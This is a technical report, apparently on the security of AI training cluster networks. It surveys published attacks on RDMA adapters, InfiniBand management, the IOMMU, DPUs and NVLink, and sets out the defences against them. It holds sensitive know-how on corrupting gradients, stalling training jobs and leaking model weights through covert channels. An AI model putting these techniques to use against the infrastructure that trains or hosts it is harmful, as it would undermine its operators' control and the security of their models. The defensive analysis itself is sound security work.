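A stopped run wastes time and money, but the operator knows it has stopped. If a component changes gradients in transit, training may continue and produce a model that is worse than it should be, or different in a way the attacker chose. This attack is much harder than stopping a run, because an ordinary module probably lacks the circuits for it.

Ordinary links have several protections against damaged data. Most fast Ethernet links use a forward error correction code that adds 30 check symbols to every 514 symbols of data. Each symbol is 10 bits, and the receiver can locate and repair up to 15 damaged symbols in the block. Next, the receiver verifies a 32-bit checksum on each Ethernet frame and discards any frame that fails. Random damage that reaches this checksum would pass it about once in 4 billion times. RDMA traffic carries a further checksum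 from one adapter to the other, which also catches damage inside a switch.

These checks work well against noise, dirty connectors and failing lasers. But none of them uses a secret key, so a module could change a gradient and then recalculate them all. Only encryption outside the module would prevent that. A module that changed data without recalculating the checks would only cause discarded frames and a slow link.

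Checksums also don't catch silent data corruption in a defective GPU, because the GPU produces the wrong number before the checksum is computed. Wan and colleagues warn that averaging the gradients then hides which machine the error came from. Meta attributed six of its 419 interruptions to such corruption. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) traced occasional jumps in a model's error to one faulty GPU.

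Finding the source of a fault is slow even when nobody is hiding it. At ByteDance, NVIDIA's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of cases, and engineers once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to identify the faulty machines. For the hardest cases, ByteDance arranges its machines in a grid and reruns a smaller version of the job on each row and then on each column. The faulty machine is where the bad row and column cross. This method works only if the fault recurs during the test. A malicious module could stay inactive without its trigger, and the smaller job might not use the same links. Operators begin these investigations because the error has jumped or the numbers have become invalid. An attacker who made small changes could avoid both symptoms, although such changes might also have little effect on the finished model.

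### What redundancy can absorb

Checkpoints limit how much work a job loses when it stops. If a job saves its state every 30 minutes, a failure destroys 15 minutes of work on average. Wan and colleagues report that restarting a job on about 10,000 GPUs often takes more than 10 minutes. Their system saves a checkpoint at every step, in the memory of other machines, and slows training by less than 0.9%. With it, a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on productive training.

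Frequent checkpoints matter more against an attacker than against accidents. A job that saves every 30 minutes would make no progress if someone broke a link every 20 minutes. Checkpoints help against corruption only if the operator keeps old ones and can tell when the corruption began, because every later checkpoint includes its effects.

Multiple connections keep a job running when a link fails. An adapter with two ports can connect to two switches, and OpenAI divides each adapter's capacity among four or eight parallel networks, called planes. With eight planes, an adapter that loses one link loses about 12% of its capacity. Software can also add some protection. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a replacement for NCCL that tolerates faults while the job runs, built because restarts after link failures had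 become too expensive.

But OpenAI's design still has a weak point: each adapter's four links all run through one transceiver. If this module flaps, all four links drop, the connections fail, and the job cannot continue. Araujo and colleagues say such events are rare, which makes accidental failures less of a concern but has no bearing on the risk from a kill switch. Using a separate module for each plane would remove this weak point, at extra cost.

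Using several suppliers helps only if the operator plans where each supplier's modules go. In the example above, scattering one maker's modules at random put 36% of the links at risk. Using the same make at both ends of each link would reduce this to 20%. Better still, an operator with separate modules for each plane could use a different supplier for each one. A kill switch in one supplier's modules would then disable one plane in four, and a slow plane would stand out against the others. However, two brands may still contain the same signal-processing chip and therefore share its firmware.

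Operators usually stock spares to cover accidental failures. ByteDance assumes that machines fail independently and keeps enough standby machines to cover 99% of cases, or four for a job on 1,024 machines. The same method applied to the 18,500 links would cover 19 failures a month, but the kill switch would cause 6,660. Spares of the same make might also contain the same hidden function.

Staged firmware changes limit the damage from a bad update. The operator installs the new version on a small share of the modules and watches them for several weeks before updating the rest. Staging catches firmware that fails soon after installation, but not a function that stays dormant until a signal triggers it after every module has been updated. An operator can leave some network planes on the previous version for longer, though their modules then keep any flaws the update was meant to fix.

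## Network adapters with direct access to memory

A transceiver can access only the data on its own link. The network adapter behind it can also read and write the server's memory, which RDMA requires. An attacker can exploit this by misusing a genuine adapter from elsewhere in the cluster or by taking over the adapter itself.

### An RDMA write step by step

Suppose a program on server A needs to place a block of gradients in the memory of server B.

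1. The program on B registers a region of memory with its adapter. The adapter records the region's address and generates two keys for it, an lkey for local programs and an rkey for other machines.
2. The two programs set up a connection. Each end is a pair of queues, one for sending and one for receiving, with a 24-bit number that identifies it. The programs exchange these numbers and the starting values of their packet counters. B's program also sends A the region's address and rkey.
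3. A's program puts a write request in its send queue without going through the operating system.
4. A's adapter takes the data from A's memory and sends it in packets. The request includes B's connection number, a packet sequence number, the rkey and the address to write to.
5. B's adapter verifies the checksums, looks up the connection and compares the sequence number with its own counter. It then checks that this connection may use this rkey for this address, and writes the data to memory.

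When machine A uses remote direct memory access (RDMA) to write to machine B's memory, B's processor takes no part in the transfer, and B's program is notified only if A sends a separate message. The same is true of remote reads. *Securing RDMA for High-Performance Datacenter Storage Systems* lists such unauditable accesses among the main obstacles to making RDMA secure.

*An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) notes that a machine with both the rkey and the address can read or write the memory region without any higher-level authentication. The connection number and sequence number add some protection because a packet with wrong values has no effect. But all four values normally cross the network unencrypted, so anyone who can read the traffic can copy them. Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues warned of this when they proposed sRDMA, an encrypted version of the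 protocol. NVIDIA's security guide for InfiniBand describes the keys as access tokens that play no part in cryptographic operations.

The data exposed by a stolen rkey depends on what memory the program registered. Communication libraries often pass data through buffers of a few megabytes, so a stolen key would expose gradients in transit but not the whole model. If a program registers all the weights on a GPU, which might be 14 gigabytes, an attacker with the key could read them over a 400-gigabit link in about 0.3 seconds.

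### Guessing the credentials

An attacker who cannot see the traffic has to guess these values. *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) investigated how hard that is on InfiniBand and RoCE, which carries the same kind of packets over Ethernet. It considered attackers inside the network and on the servers. In one scenario, the attacker has administrator rights on one server and wants to interfere with a connection between two others. The attacker can forge the sender address on its packets but cannot see the victims' traffic.

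The researchers' code repository, maintained by Taranov and Rothenberger, lists ten vulnerabilities and six attacks. Several of the vulnerabilities make the credentials easier to guess:

| Value | Size | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Connection number | 24 bits | Adapters assign numbers in sequence |
| Packet sequence number | 24 bits | Starts at a fixed value in some cases |
| rkey | 32 bits | Generator has too little randomness, starts from a fixed state and serves several users |
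| Memory address | 64 bits | Successive regions are next to each other |

When users share a key generator, an attacker who can legitimately register memory on a server learns roughly which keys other users have. *A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) had already warned that many storage systems register a few large regions, so one correct guess exposes a large amount of memory.

Protection domains, which record the connections that may use each key, can also be a weakness. If a program puts all its connections in one domain, a key given to one client works for every other client too.

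ReDMArk's attacks included injecting packets into other machines' connections, accessing memory without permission, and forcing a connection into an error state. A request with a wrong rkey normally causes the same error state, so an attacker cannot try all 4.3 billion keys over one connection. If the keys are predictable, the attacker needs only a few guesses.

A year later, *NeVerMore*, by the same group (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022), tested 31 adapters of five models: the ConnectX-3, ConnectX-5 and ConnectX-6 Dx from Mellanox (now part of NVIDIA), and two from Broadcom. All five models assigned connection numbers in sequence. After a restart, the first number was always between 16 and 1,536, out of 16.8 million possible numbers.

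NeVerMore also showed that an attacker may not need administrator rights. RDMA packets contain the receiver's connection number but not the sender's, and none of the tested adapters prevented two local programs from connecting to the same remote endpoint. An ordinary user on server A could therefore send packets that server B could not distinguish from another program's on A, even if that program was part of the operating system. Trying every sequence number took 1.6 seconds on a 25-gigabit ConnectX-6 Dx.

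The researchers used this method to gain unauthorised access to disks on a storage server through NVMe over Fabrics, a protocol for reaching solid-state drives over a network. In a training cluster, such disks might hold training data or checkpoints, although many clusters use other storage systems.

This kind of attack sends millions of packets with wrong sequence numbers within seconds. An operator could detect it from the adapter's error counters, if the adapter counts such packets and someone has set an alarm for them.

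### Remedies, and what remains

In a conference talk, Taranov (2021) counted eight remedies in ReDMArk. According to the paper, operators can deploy them in existing networks. Software can choose random starting sequence numbers and give each client its own protection domain. It can also use memory windows, an existing RDMA feature that can tie a key to a single connection.

Some problems need changes to the adapters. Taranov and colleagues suggest countering the injection attack by adding a four-byte field with the sender's connection number, which would change the packet format. A firmware update could instead forbid two connections to the same destination, but this would slow down new connections and might reveal who is connected to whom. *Bedrock*, by Xing, Hsu and colleagues, moves the defence into programmable switches, which authenticate senders, control access and keep logs. This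 requires no changes to the adapters, but the operator has to trust the switches.

It is unclear how widely the weak number generators persist in newer cards, because the newest card in the 2022 tests was the ConnectX-6 Dx and clusters with GB200 processors use later models. Operators can check their own cards by opening a few dozen connections and examining the numbers generated. It is easier to judge whether the protocol's weaknesses persist, because fixing them would require changes that both old and new adapters support. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) still describes the current version of RoCE as leaving headers and contents open to observation, and describes rkeys and sequence checks as insufficient.

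### Slowing down other users

An attacker needs fewer credentials to deny service than to read memory. RDMA networks prevent overload with congestion notices, which make the sending adapter slow down. In NeVerMore, an attacker with administrator rights on another server forged these notices, which required only the victim's connection number. The victim's throughput fell from 2,713 to 0.04 megabytes a second. One such connection could stall a synchronous training job. The researchers sent 10 million forged packets in 20 seconds, so a sudden rise in congestion notices on one connection would be a clue to such an attack.

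The researchers also found that any user could send a false disconnect message to a connection elsewhere in the network. The message needs two secret keys, but the Linux connection manager generated them so predictably that the researchers' tool could find local keys within an hour. The applications, not the adapters, closed the connection because they accepted the message as genuine.

*Noisy Neighbor* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025) examines the resources inside the adapter, using two servers with NVIDIA BlueField-3 adapters. Containers, which are isolated environments for running programs, shared each adapter. Each container had its own "virtual function", one of several that make a single physical adapter look like many.

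| Measurement | Before the attack | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's bandwidth, when the attacker floods the adapter with connections and requests | 26.6 Gbit/s | 1.6 Gbit/s |
| Victim's delay, when the attacker keeps accessing new memory addresses | 1.56 microseconds | 1,746 microseconds |

Part of the bandwidth loss comes from ordinary sharing. In a test with three victims, the adapter divided its capacity in almost exact proportion to the number of connections each one had open, so any tenant can take a larger share by opening more. But the attacker used less than 5 gigabits a second, so sharing does not account for most of the 26.6 gigabits. That capacity went unused because the adapter was busy handling requests and reloading its small internal caches.

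Even when the attacker's bandwidth was capped at 4 gigabits a second, the other containers lost 73.4% of their throughput. Kim and colleagues propose a system that monitors how each container uses the adapter's internal resources and slows down abusers, but they have not built it. Their test servers used desktop processors and reached only a fraction of the 400 gigabits a second that NVIDIA advertises for the BlueField-3. The percentages may therefore differ in a real cluster, but the shared caches that cause the problem are part of the adapter.

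The caches can also leak information. An adapter responds faster to a request for data it has recently handled, because the related address information is still in its cache. *Pythia*, presented at USENIX Security in 2019, describes how an attacker on one client machine measured this difference to learn which data another client had read from a shared server. The researchers tested four adapters, in a laboratory and in a public cloud, and reported 97% accuracy at 57 microseconds per attempt. This leak is minor for a training cluster because it reveals access patterns, not contents, and a training job's patterns are repetitive. It might matter more for a storage server that several customers share.

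### The subnet manager in an InfiniBand network

InfiniBand has a central program called the subnet manager, which discovers every adapter and switch, assigns addresses and fills in the switches' routing tables. It can run on an ordinary server, a switch or a dedicated appliance.

According to NVIDIA's guide, the subnet manager gives each device its own 64-bit management key (M_Key) and uses that key to authenticate itself. A device drops configuration commands that contain the wrong key. Another key, the SM_Key, stops an unregistered program from taking over when a standby manager replaces the active one.

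The manager also divides the network into partitions, so that servers in one partition cannot exchange ordinary traffic with servers in another. Every ordinary packet carries a 16-bit partition key, or P_Key. Fifteen bits identify the partition, and the remaining bit shows whether the sender is a full or a limited member. A receiver accepts a packet if the fifteen bits match its own and at least one side is a full member. A storage server could be a full member that serves many customers, while the customers, as limited members, could not contact one another. The adapter checks the P_Key, and the neighbouring switch can check it too, which helps if an attacker has taken over the adapter.

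Someone who controls the manager can stop a job by withdrawing routes or isolating servers. They can also move a server into a partition where it does not belong, or route traffic through a switch they have already compromised. Controlling the manager does not give an attacker the rkeys that protect memory, but they can read the rkeys from unencrypted traffic they have rerouted.

An attacker can gain this control by taking over the manager's server or by impersonating the manager from an ordinary server. Whether impersonation works depends largely on the settings. At the lowest protection level, a device includes its M_Key in the reply to a simple query, so the key provides no protection. Another setting determines how long a device remains protected if the manager stops responding. A limited period lets a replacement manager recover the device, but it may also let an attacker take control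 of the device if they can stop the original manager from responding.

NVIDIA's guide also warns against relying on the identity that an adapter reports. Each device has a 64-bit identifier, and a compromised adapter could report another device's. The manager isolates devices with duplicate identifiers, so an attacker could cut off the genuine device this way. NVIDIA's solution is a file that lists which device belongs on which switch port. The operator has to update it whenever the cabling changes.

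The guide describes InfiniBand's reliable connections as implemented in hardware, with "no software access to the protocol". But in NeVerMore, researchers with administrator rights on a server in an InfiniBand cluster could change the server's network address with a standard diagnostic tool. The manager could take several seconds to restore the correct address, which was long enough to start injecting packets.

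NVIDIA offers a firewall in the adapter's firmware that prevents a server from sending management packets, and this would probably block the change of address. Operators have to enable it, and a customer with administrator rights on the server could switch it off unless the operator also enables a feature called Secure Host.

### What the adapter can reach inside the server

All these protections depend on the adapter applying its own rules. If an attacker controls the adapter's firmware, the rkey check no longer protects the server's memory, because the adapter performs that check.

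An adapter connects to the server over PCIe, the standard internal connection for GPUs, disks and network cards. PCIe lets the adapter access memory directly. *Thunderclap* (Markettos, Rothwell et al., 2019) explains that without further restrictions, such a device can read and write all of the system's memory and fully compromise the computer.

The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), a circuit between the devices and the memory, restricts which memory each device can access. The operating system gives the IOMMU a table of the memory pages that each device may use, and the IOMMU blocks access to all other pages. A page is usually 4,096 bytes.

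To test this protection, Markettos and colleagues built a device that behaved like a working network card but also attacked its host. They connected it to computers running macOS, FreeBSD and Linux. The protections in all three systems fell short. The device could extract secrets from memory or obtain full administrative control, according to The Register (2019). The researchers stressed that their direct memory access (DMA) attacks worked even when the IOMMU was "enabled and configured to defend against DMA attacks" (as quoted in The Hacker News, 2019).

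Even a correctly working IOMMU can leave unrelated data exposed to a network card. The card needs access to some memory, and the operating system decides what else is stored there. If a buffer for a small packet fills only part of a page, the card can read whatever is in the rest of the page. If the page also contains instructions for the operating system, the card may be able to alter them.

Thunderclap tested laptops and desktops with plug-in devices, and operating systems have changed since 2019, so its specific attacks may not work on a current server. But the underlying problem is greater with RDMA, because programs deliberately register large regions of memory and the IOMMU has to let the adapter use them. Even a perfect IOMMU would therefore let a compromised adapter read and change gradients in registered buffers, though it would block access to all other memory, such as memory holding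 passwords or the operating system's code.

Operators also have a reason to weaken this protection, because on some servers strict isolation routes transfers between an adapter and a GPU through the main processor, which slows them down. One of the simplest and most useful checks on a training server is therefore whether the IOMMU is active and in which mode.

### Data processing units

A cloud company can use a data processing unit (DPU), such as NVIDIA's BlueField, to protect the network from a hostile server. The company runs its firewall and access rules on the DPU's own processors, where a customer with full control of the server cannot change them. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System* proposes also moving the software that connects to storage onto a BlueField-3. Each customer would get separate protection domains and short-lived rkeys, and the server would not need to handle the storage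 system's credentials.

This protection fails if the customer can take over the DPU. On 1 July 2026, NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in ConnectX adapters and BlueField DPUs that could make this possible. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains in *CVE-2025-23351* (2026) that a local user with access to a virtual function could write outside the intended memory and possibly run their own code on the device. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. The attack is not complicated and requires only low privileges, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026). Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) covers another flaw, published the same day, with an identical description and score.

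Cloud companies normally give each customer on a shared adapter a virtual function, and every container in Noisy Neighbor had one. The users whom the DPU should keep apart could therefore exploit the flaws.

NVIDIA fixed another flaw, also scored 9.0, later that month. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* reported that the flaw was in a component that presents virtual network cards to the server, and that it let an attacker write chosen data to chosen places in memory. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) dates the patches to 28 July.

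A compromised DPU would be worse than a compromised server in some respects. The DPU handles the server's traffic before encryption, enforces the rules that should contain the attacker, and connects to the operator's management systems. Security software on the server would probably not detect the compromise. Some designs also give the DPU access to more data. In one that engineers presented at Netdev, a Linux networking conference, the DPU keeps a copy of the memory that the server has registered for RDMA.

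Operators therefore need to update DPU firmware as urgently as any other exposed system, soon after each release. They can check each card's reported version against the list of affected versions, but a compromised card might report a false one, so reliable proof of the version requires attestation.

### Encryption from adapter to adapter

Unlike MACsec, encryption between adapters covers the whole route, so it stops eavesdropping and forgery by the switches as well as by transceivers and cables.

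*The Computer System Trail* (2026) says RDMA rules out ordinary web encryption (TLS) because the operating system takes no part in the transfer. A program could still encrypt its data before the adapter sends it, but this would take processor time at every training step. Encryption circuits in the adapter avoid using that processor time.

IPsec is the oldest of the main options and protects all traffic between two network addresses. Google's PSP works similarly but can use a separate key for every connection. The receiving adapter calculates the key from a master key and a number in the packet, so it does not have to store thousands of keys. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group that adapts Ethernet for AI clusters, included an optional transport security layer in its 2025 specification. This layer lets all the adapters in a job form a group based on a common key.

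Bandwidth is a small part of the cost. IPsec adds roughly 35 bytes to a packet and PSP about 40, or around 1% of a packet with 4,096 bytes of data. Key management is harder. In a cluster with N adapters, the number of possible pairs is

N × (N − 1) / 2

or about 200 million for the cluster of 20,016 GPUs described earlier, with one adapter per GPU. Most pairs never communicate, but a large job still needs a great many keys. A group key solves this problem, though it makes the secrecy of the whole job depend on every adapter in the group.

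Encryption also conflicts with some optimisations. With NVIDIA's SHARP, InfiniBand switches add up gradients as they pass through, which reduces traffic and saves the GPUs work. A switch cannot add encrypted gradients unless it has the key, so an operator has to choose between using SHARP and keeping gradients hidden from the switches.

Encryption by the adapter does not protect its users from one another. Taranov and colleagues set up an IPsec connection between two ConnectX-6 Dx cards and injected packets into another user's connection. Because IPsec applied one key to all traffic between the two addresses, the adapter encrypted the forged packets just like the genuine ones. ReDMArk's older tool failed this test because it created packets outside the adapter's normal RDMA functions. The false disconnect messages also worked despite IPsec. Separate keys for each connection should prevent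 the injection, provided the adapter does not let one user send under another user's key.

None of these methods helps if the adapter itself is compromised, because the adapter has the keys and receives the data unencrypted. The GPU would have to encrypt the data before passing it to the adapter. The draft SL5 standard moves in this direction by requiring encryption between accelerators. The adapter could still delay or drop packets, as a transceiver on a MACsec link can.

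### Shared clusters and single-owner clusters

Which of these attacks matter depends on who uses the cluster. In a public cloud, strangers may share an adapter. They could exploit flaws that require access to a virtual function, slow each other down, or observe each other's access patterns.

If a cloud company rents out whole servers, customers don't share a network adapter at the same time. But each customer then usually has administrator rights, which the attacker in ReDMArk needs to forge packets. The customer can also try to tamper with the adapter's firmware, and the next customer might receive the same card. The company therefore needs strict partitions, a firewall for management packets, and a firmware check between customers.

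*An RDMA-First Object Storage System* describes RDMA's simple keys as suitable for trusted high-performance clusters. This is reasonable if the owner trusts every user and program. However, Taranov and colleagues write that private clusters typically have ordinary users on shared machines. An AI company may have hundreds of researchers with accounts, and an intruder who steals one researcher's password gets that researcher's access. The company can reduce the risk by running only one job on each server, keeping experiments in a separate partition from the main training run, and encrypting traffic to storage.

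These measures achieve less inside a single large training run, because every server in the job needs permission to write to the memory of some of the others and so already has the necessary connections and keys. An intruder with administrator rights on one server can therefore send false gradients without forging anything. Programmers set the main limits on such an intruder when they choose how much memory each program registers, whether its keys also allow reading, and how soon those keys expire.

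## NVLink and the switches inside a GPU rack

GPUs in the same rack exchange data over NVLink, which lets a program on one GPU read and write another GPU's memory directly, without network adapters or rkeys. Training software often spreads a model's weights over the GPUs that can exchange data fastest, so whoever decides which GPUs may reach each other controls access to much of the model.

### A rack that works like one machine

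NVIDIA calls the 72-GPU rack described earlier the GB200 NVL72. Each GPU has 18 NVLink connections, which run over copper cables to 18 different switch chips. The rack has nine switch trays, each with two of these chips. This traffic passes through no optical transceivers, but a compromised switch tray would carry about a ninth of the traffic between GPUs.

Counting both directions, NVIDIA lists the NVLink bandwidth of each GPU as 1,800 gigabytes a second in this generation and 3,600 in the newer Rubin. This generation's 900 gigabytes a second in one direction is 18 times the speed of a 400-gigabit network link. At that rate, a terabyte of weights could leave a GPU in 1.1 seconds.

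A program on GPU A uses the memory of GPU B as follows:

1. A program on B reserves a block of memory and allows others to share it.
2. The program on A asks its driver, the system software that controls the GPU, to map the block. The driver adds the block to A's page tables, which record where each memory address leads. If the two GPUs are in different trays, a service called IMEX coordinates this between the servers.
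3. The program on A reads or writes the new address with an ordinary instruction. The hardware sends the request over NVLink, a switch forwards it, and B's memory supplies or stores the data.

NVLink also divides data into packets, but the hardware does this without involving the program. In RDMA, the receiving adapter checks an rkey with every request, whereas NVLink's main check happens when the driver creates the mapping, and later requests carry no such key. An eavesdropper therefore has no key to copy. But an attacker who takes over the driver could probably create unapproved mappings, and B's program would not detect the access.

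GPUs can reach each other over NVLink only if they are in the same group, called a partition. NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management* explains that all 72 GPUs in an NVL72 belong to a single partition by default. An administrator can divide them into smaller partitions. Each GPU then belongs to only one partition, and partitions do not share NVLink connections, according to NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management*.

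A program called Fabric Manager controls the NVLink network, and another, the NVLink Subnet Manager, manages the switches. NVIDIA adapted the Subnet Manager from its InfiniBand software. The switch trays run an operating system called NVOS, and an administrator can change partitions by entering commands on a switch.

### Spying through a shared cache

Programs can also learn about each other without permission to read each other's data, because they compete for the same hardware. *Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to show this between GPUs, using a DGX-1, a server with eight P100 GPUs joined by NVLink.

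Each P100 has a 4-megabyte cache that holds recently used data. The researchers found that when a program on GPU B reads memory on GPU A, the data goes into A's cache, not B's. A spy program on B can therefore compete for space in A's cache without running anything on A. It fills part of the cache with its own data, waits, and times how long it takes to read that data again. A slow read means another program has pushed the spy's data out.

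The researchers first used this as a covert channel, a hidden way for two cooperating programs to communicate. The sender pushed out the spy's data to signal a 1 and did nothing to signal a 0. The channel reached 3.95 megabytes a second with 1.3% errors.

They then spied on programs that did not cooperate. An image classifier used the pattern of slow reads to identify which of six standard programs was running, and was correct in 99.91% of 7,200 tests. In another test, the victim trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits. The average number of slow reads rose from 5,653 for a network with 64 neurons in its hidden layer to 10,197 for one with 512. The spy could tell four network sizes apart and see that training made two passes through the data.

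The spy program needed only an ordinary account, but it had to run on a GPU with a direct NVLink connection to the victim's GPU and be able to reserve memory on the victim's GPU. The machine was otherwise idle, and other programs would have added noise. The attack also only had to tell apart four known versions of a tiny network, which is much easier than working out the design of a large language model. Dutta and colleagues measured similar cache timings on newer V100 GPUs but carried out the attacks on the P100s. They do not report a reply from NVIDIA.

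### Later experiments

An attacker can also time transfers over the NVLink connection itself, since heavy traffic from one program delays another's. Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (*Beyond the Bridge*, 2024) used this delay to send 45.5 kilobits a second between two GPUs and to identify applications.

An attacker can sometimes use traffic counters instead of timing. NVIDIA's software has let ordinary users read counters of NVLink traffic, and these counters leaked information between applications on a P100 server. They even leaked information between separate instances on Google's cloud, with eight V100 GPUs. Operators can prevent this leak by restricting the counters to administrators.

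Two experiments from 2026 used newer hardware but did not involve NVLink between GPUs. *PAGE404* (2026) examines the GH200, which joins a processor and a GPU through a related link, NVLink-C2C. The hardware moves blocks of memory between the two, causing delays that other users of the same GPU can detect. The researchers divided the GPU with Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), NVIDIA's feature for isolating customers on one chip, but information still leaked between the partitions. An attacker could distinguish workloads with about 90% accuracy and estimate how many tokens, or pieces of text, a language model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. GB200 trays also use NVLink-C2C, but the experiments do not show that they leak in the same way.

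Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, found a leak between GPUs that were not connected by NVLink. Both GPUs accessed the server's main memory through the same memory controller. When the victim's GPU wrote to many different pages of that memory, the attacker's reads slowed down. These slowdowns revealed how long a language model took to answer, and the attacker could rank the answers by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. For models that give short refusals, the attacker could also infer whether the model had refused a request, with up to 95.5% accuracy.

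The attack failed on about a third of new victim processes and against a common production setup that moved its data in bursts. The leak disappeared when the researchers switched off the IOMMU, but doing so also removes the IOMMU's protection against compromised devices. Placing customers on separate memory controllers also nearly removed the signal.

The covert channels differ widely in speed. At these rates, a one-terabyte weight file would take:

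| Experiment | What the two programs share | Speed | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues | One GPU's cache, reached over NVLink | 3.95 megabytes/s | 2.9 days |
| Zhang and colleagues | An NVLink connection | 45.5 kilobits/s | 5.6 years |
| *PAGE404* | One GPU divided by MIG | 8.1 kilobits/s | 31 years |
| Song and colleagues | The server's memory controller | 20 bits/s | Over 12,000 years |

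Even the slowest channel could send a 256-bit encryption key in 13 seconds.

### What carries over to a cluster with one owner

All these attacks require the attacker to run code on the same machine as the victim. When a cloud company rents out single GPUs, any customer can do that. In a training cluster with one owner, the attacker would need a stolen account, a malicious software package or the help of an employee.

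An intruder inside the training job would have little use for a side channel, because the job's GPUs already share the memory that holds the weights. A side channel would help someone who controls a different program in the same rack, such as a researcher's experiment. That person might learn when the main job is running or roughly how large some of its layers are. But large training runs usually fill whole racks, so there would be few other programs in the rack to spy from.

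A covert channel could be more useful. Suppose malicious code gets into the program that handles the weights, which the company has cut off from all outside connections. The code could signal to a second program that has one. The table's figure of 2.9 days suggests the code could feasibly leak a whole model this way, but only if both programs can use the same GPU's memory over NVLink. Placing the programs in separate partitions would block the cache attack and leave them no shared NVLink connection to congest, though they might still affect each other's timing inside a switch chip.

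The speeds might also be lower on current hardware. None of these experiments used an NVL72, whose GPUs communicate through switches. Newer GPUs have much larger caches (50 megabytes in an H100), so an attacker would have to work out the cache's structure again.

For a single owner, the side channels are a smaller concern than ordinary access to the GPUs and to the software that sets their partitions.

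### Flaws in the management software

NVIDIA has had to patch that software more than once. Its *Security Bulletin* (2026) from February covers three flaws in NVUE, an interface for configuring switches. They affected both NVOS and Cumulus Linux, NVIDIA's operating system for Ethernet switches. A Chinese vulnerability database classifies one of the flaws as command injection, which means an attacker can hide commands in a request and the switch will run them.

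More flaws followed in August. The Canadian Cyber Centre's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) lists NVOS versions before 25.0.2.4438 and 25.0.2.6077 as affected. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) specifies NVOS for GB300 racks and for a line of InfiniBand switches, so a flaw in NVOS could expose the networks both inside and between racks. AhnLab also describes two high-severity flaws in Cumulus Linux, one of which lets an attacker run code through messages that neighbouring devices exchange. Because AhnLab does not attribute those flaws to NVOS, they are not evidence that someone could take over an NVLink switch in the same way.

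For an attacker with full control of NVOS, the easiest attack would be to stop a job. Removing a few GPUs from their partition would cut them off from the rest, and one stalled rack can hold up a synchronous job across all 278 racks in the earlier example. NVIDIA warns administrators to pause users' work before changing partitions, because the changes disrupt it.

The attacker could also merge partitions that the operator meant to keep apart. This would not immediately expose any memory, because a driver would still have to create the mappings, but an intruder who already controlled a server in one partition could then try to reach GPUs in the other.

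Reading the traffic would be harder because the switch chips forward the data themselves, and the small processor that runs NVOS only configures them. An attacker would need a way to make the chips copy traffic elsewhere, and it is unclear whether they have one. It is also unclear from the published flaws whether an attacker could alter gradients as they pass through the switches.

An operator can protect the switches by keeping their management ports on a restricted network, installing NVOS updates promptly, and regularly comparing the actual partitions with the planned ones. The comparison should run on a separate machine, but even then a fully compromised switch could report false settings.

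### Encrypting NVLink

Encryption would protect the data even if someone found a way to copy it from a switch. NVIDIA offers encryption as part of confidential computing, a mode that hides a customer's data from the machine's owner and administrators while programs are using the data.

Support for NVLink depends on the generation of GPU:

| Generation | Protection of traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|
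| Hopper (H100, H200) | No NVLink encryption; one customer receives a whole group of GPUs, and the design assumes that the links between them are private |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | NVLink encryption within a server of up to eight GPUs |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | NVIDIA advertises confidential computing across the whole rack |

Hopper's approach keeps other customers out but does not protect against a compromised switch. Blackwell's encryption can protect against one if the GPUs hold the keys and the switches do not.

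*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured the cost on four B200 GPUs in one server:

| Measurement | Without encryption | With encryption | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying data between GPUs | – | – | 11–18% slower |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 16% slower |
| Delay of a small write | 3.7 microseconds | 14.5 microseconds | About 4 times as long |

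The paper labels the all-reduce loss as 10%, but its own speeds give 16%. The effect on a training run depends on how much time the GPUs spend waiting for one another. If a fraction f of each step goes to all-reduces that do not overlap with calculation, the step takes longer by

f × (185/156 − 1) ≈ 0.19 × f

If f is 20%, training slows by about 4%, which adds roughly three days to a 90-day run. The delay on small writes matters more for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the model, often on other GPUs. The results from four GPUs may not hold for 72.

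Encryption also doesn't change who controls the connections. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examines a B300 server in which a confidential-computing customer receives one, two, four or eight GPUs. It explains that Fabric Manager and the subnet manager run outside the customer's protected environment and configure the switches before the customer's system starts. Someone who controlled these managers could still cut the links. It is harder to judge whether they could also interfere with the setup of the encryption. A customer would also want attestation to prove which GPUs and switches it had received.

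Outsiders can check only part of the design of NVIDIA's confidential computing. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) tries to reconstruct how it works, including how the system starts and how data moves between the processor and the GPU. NVIDIA has published the source code of some parts, such as its kernel drivers, but most others are inside the GPU or available only as compiled programs, and NVIDIA's descriptions leave many technical details undefined. The researchers found weaknesses and reported them to NVIDIA.

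An outsider can measure that NVLink traffic slows down when encryption is on, but this does not reveal how the GPUs create their keys, where they store them, or whether a switch could obtain one. A buyer has to trust NVIDIA on these points or negotiate access to the firmware. Encryption also does not hide timing, so the cache and congestion attacks could still work between programs that share the hardware.

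## Intrusions into switches and management controllers, and the security of firmware updates

In 2024 a spying group hid inside Cisco Nexus switches, which are made for data centres. Sygnia, the security company that investigated, calls the group Velvet Ant and links it to China. The group got in through the part of the switches that administrators use to manage them.

### Velvet Ant in Cisco's switches

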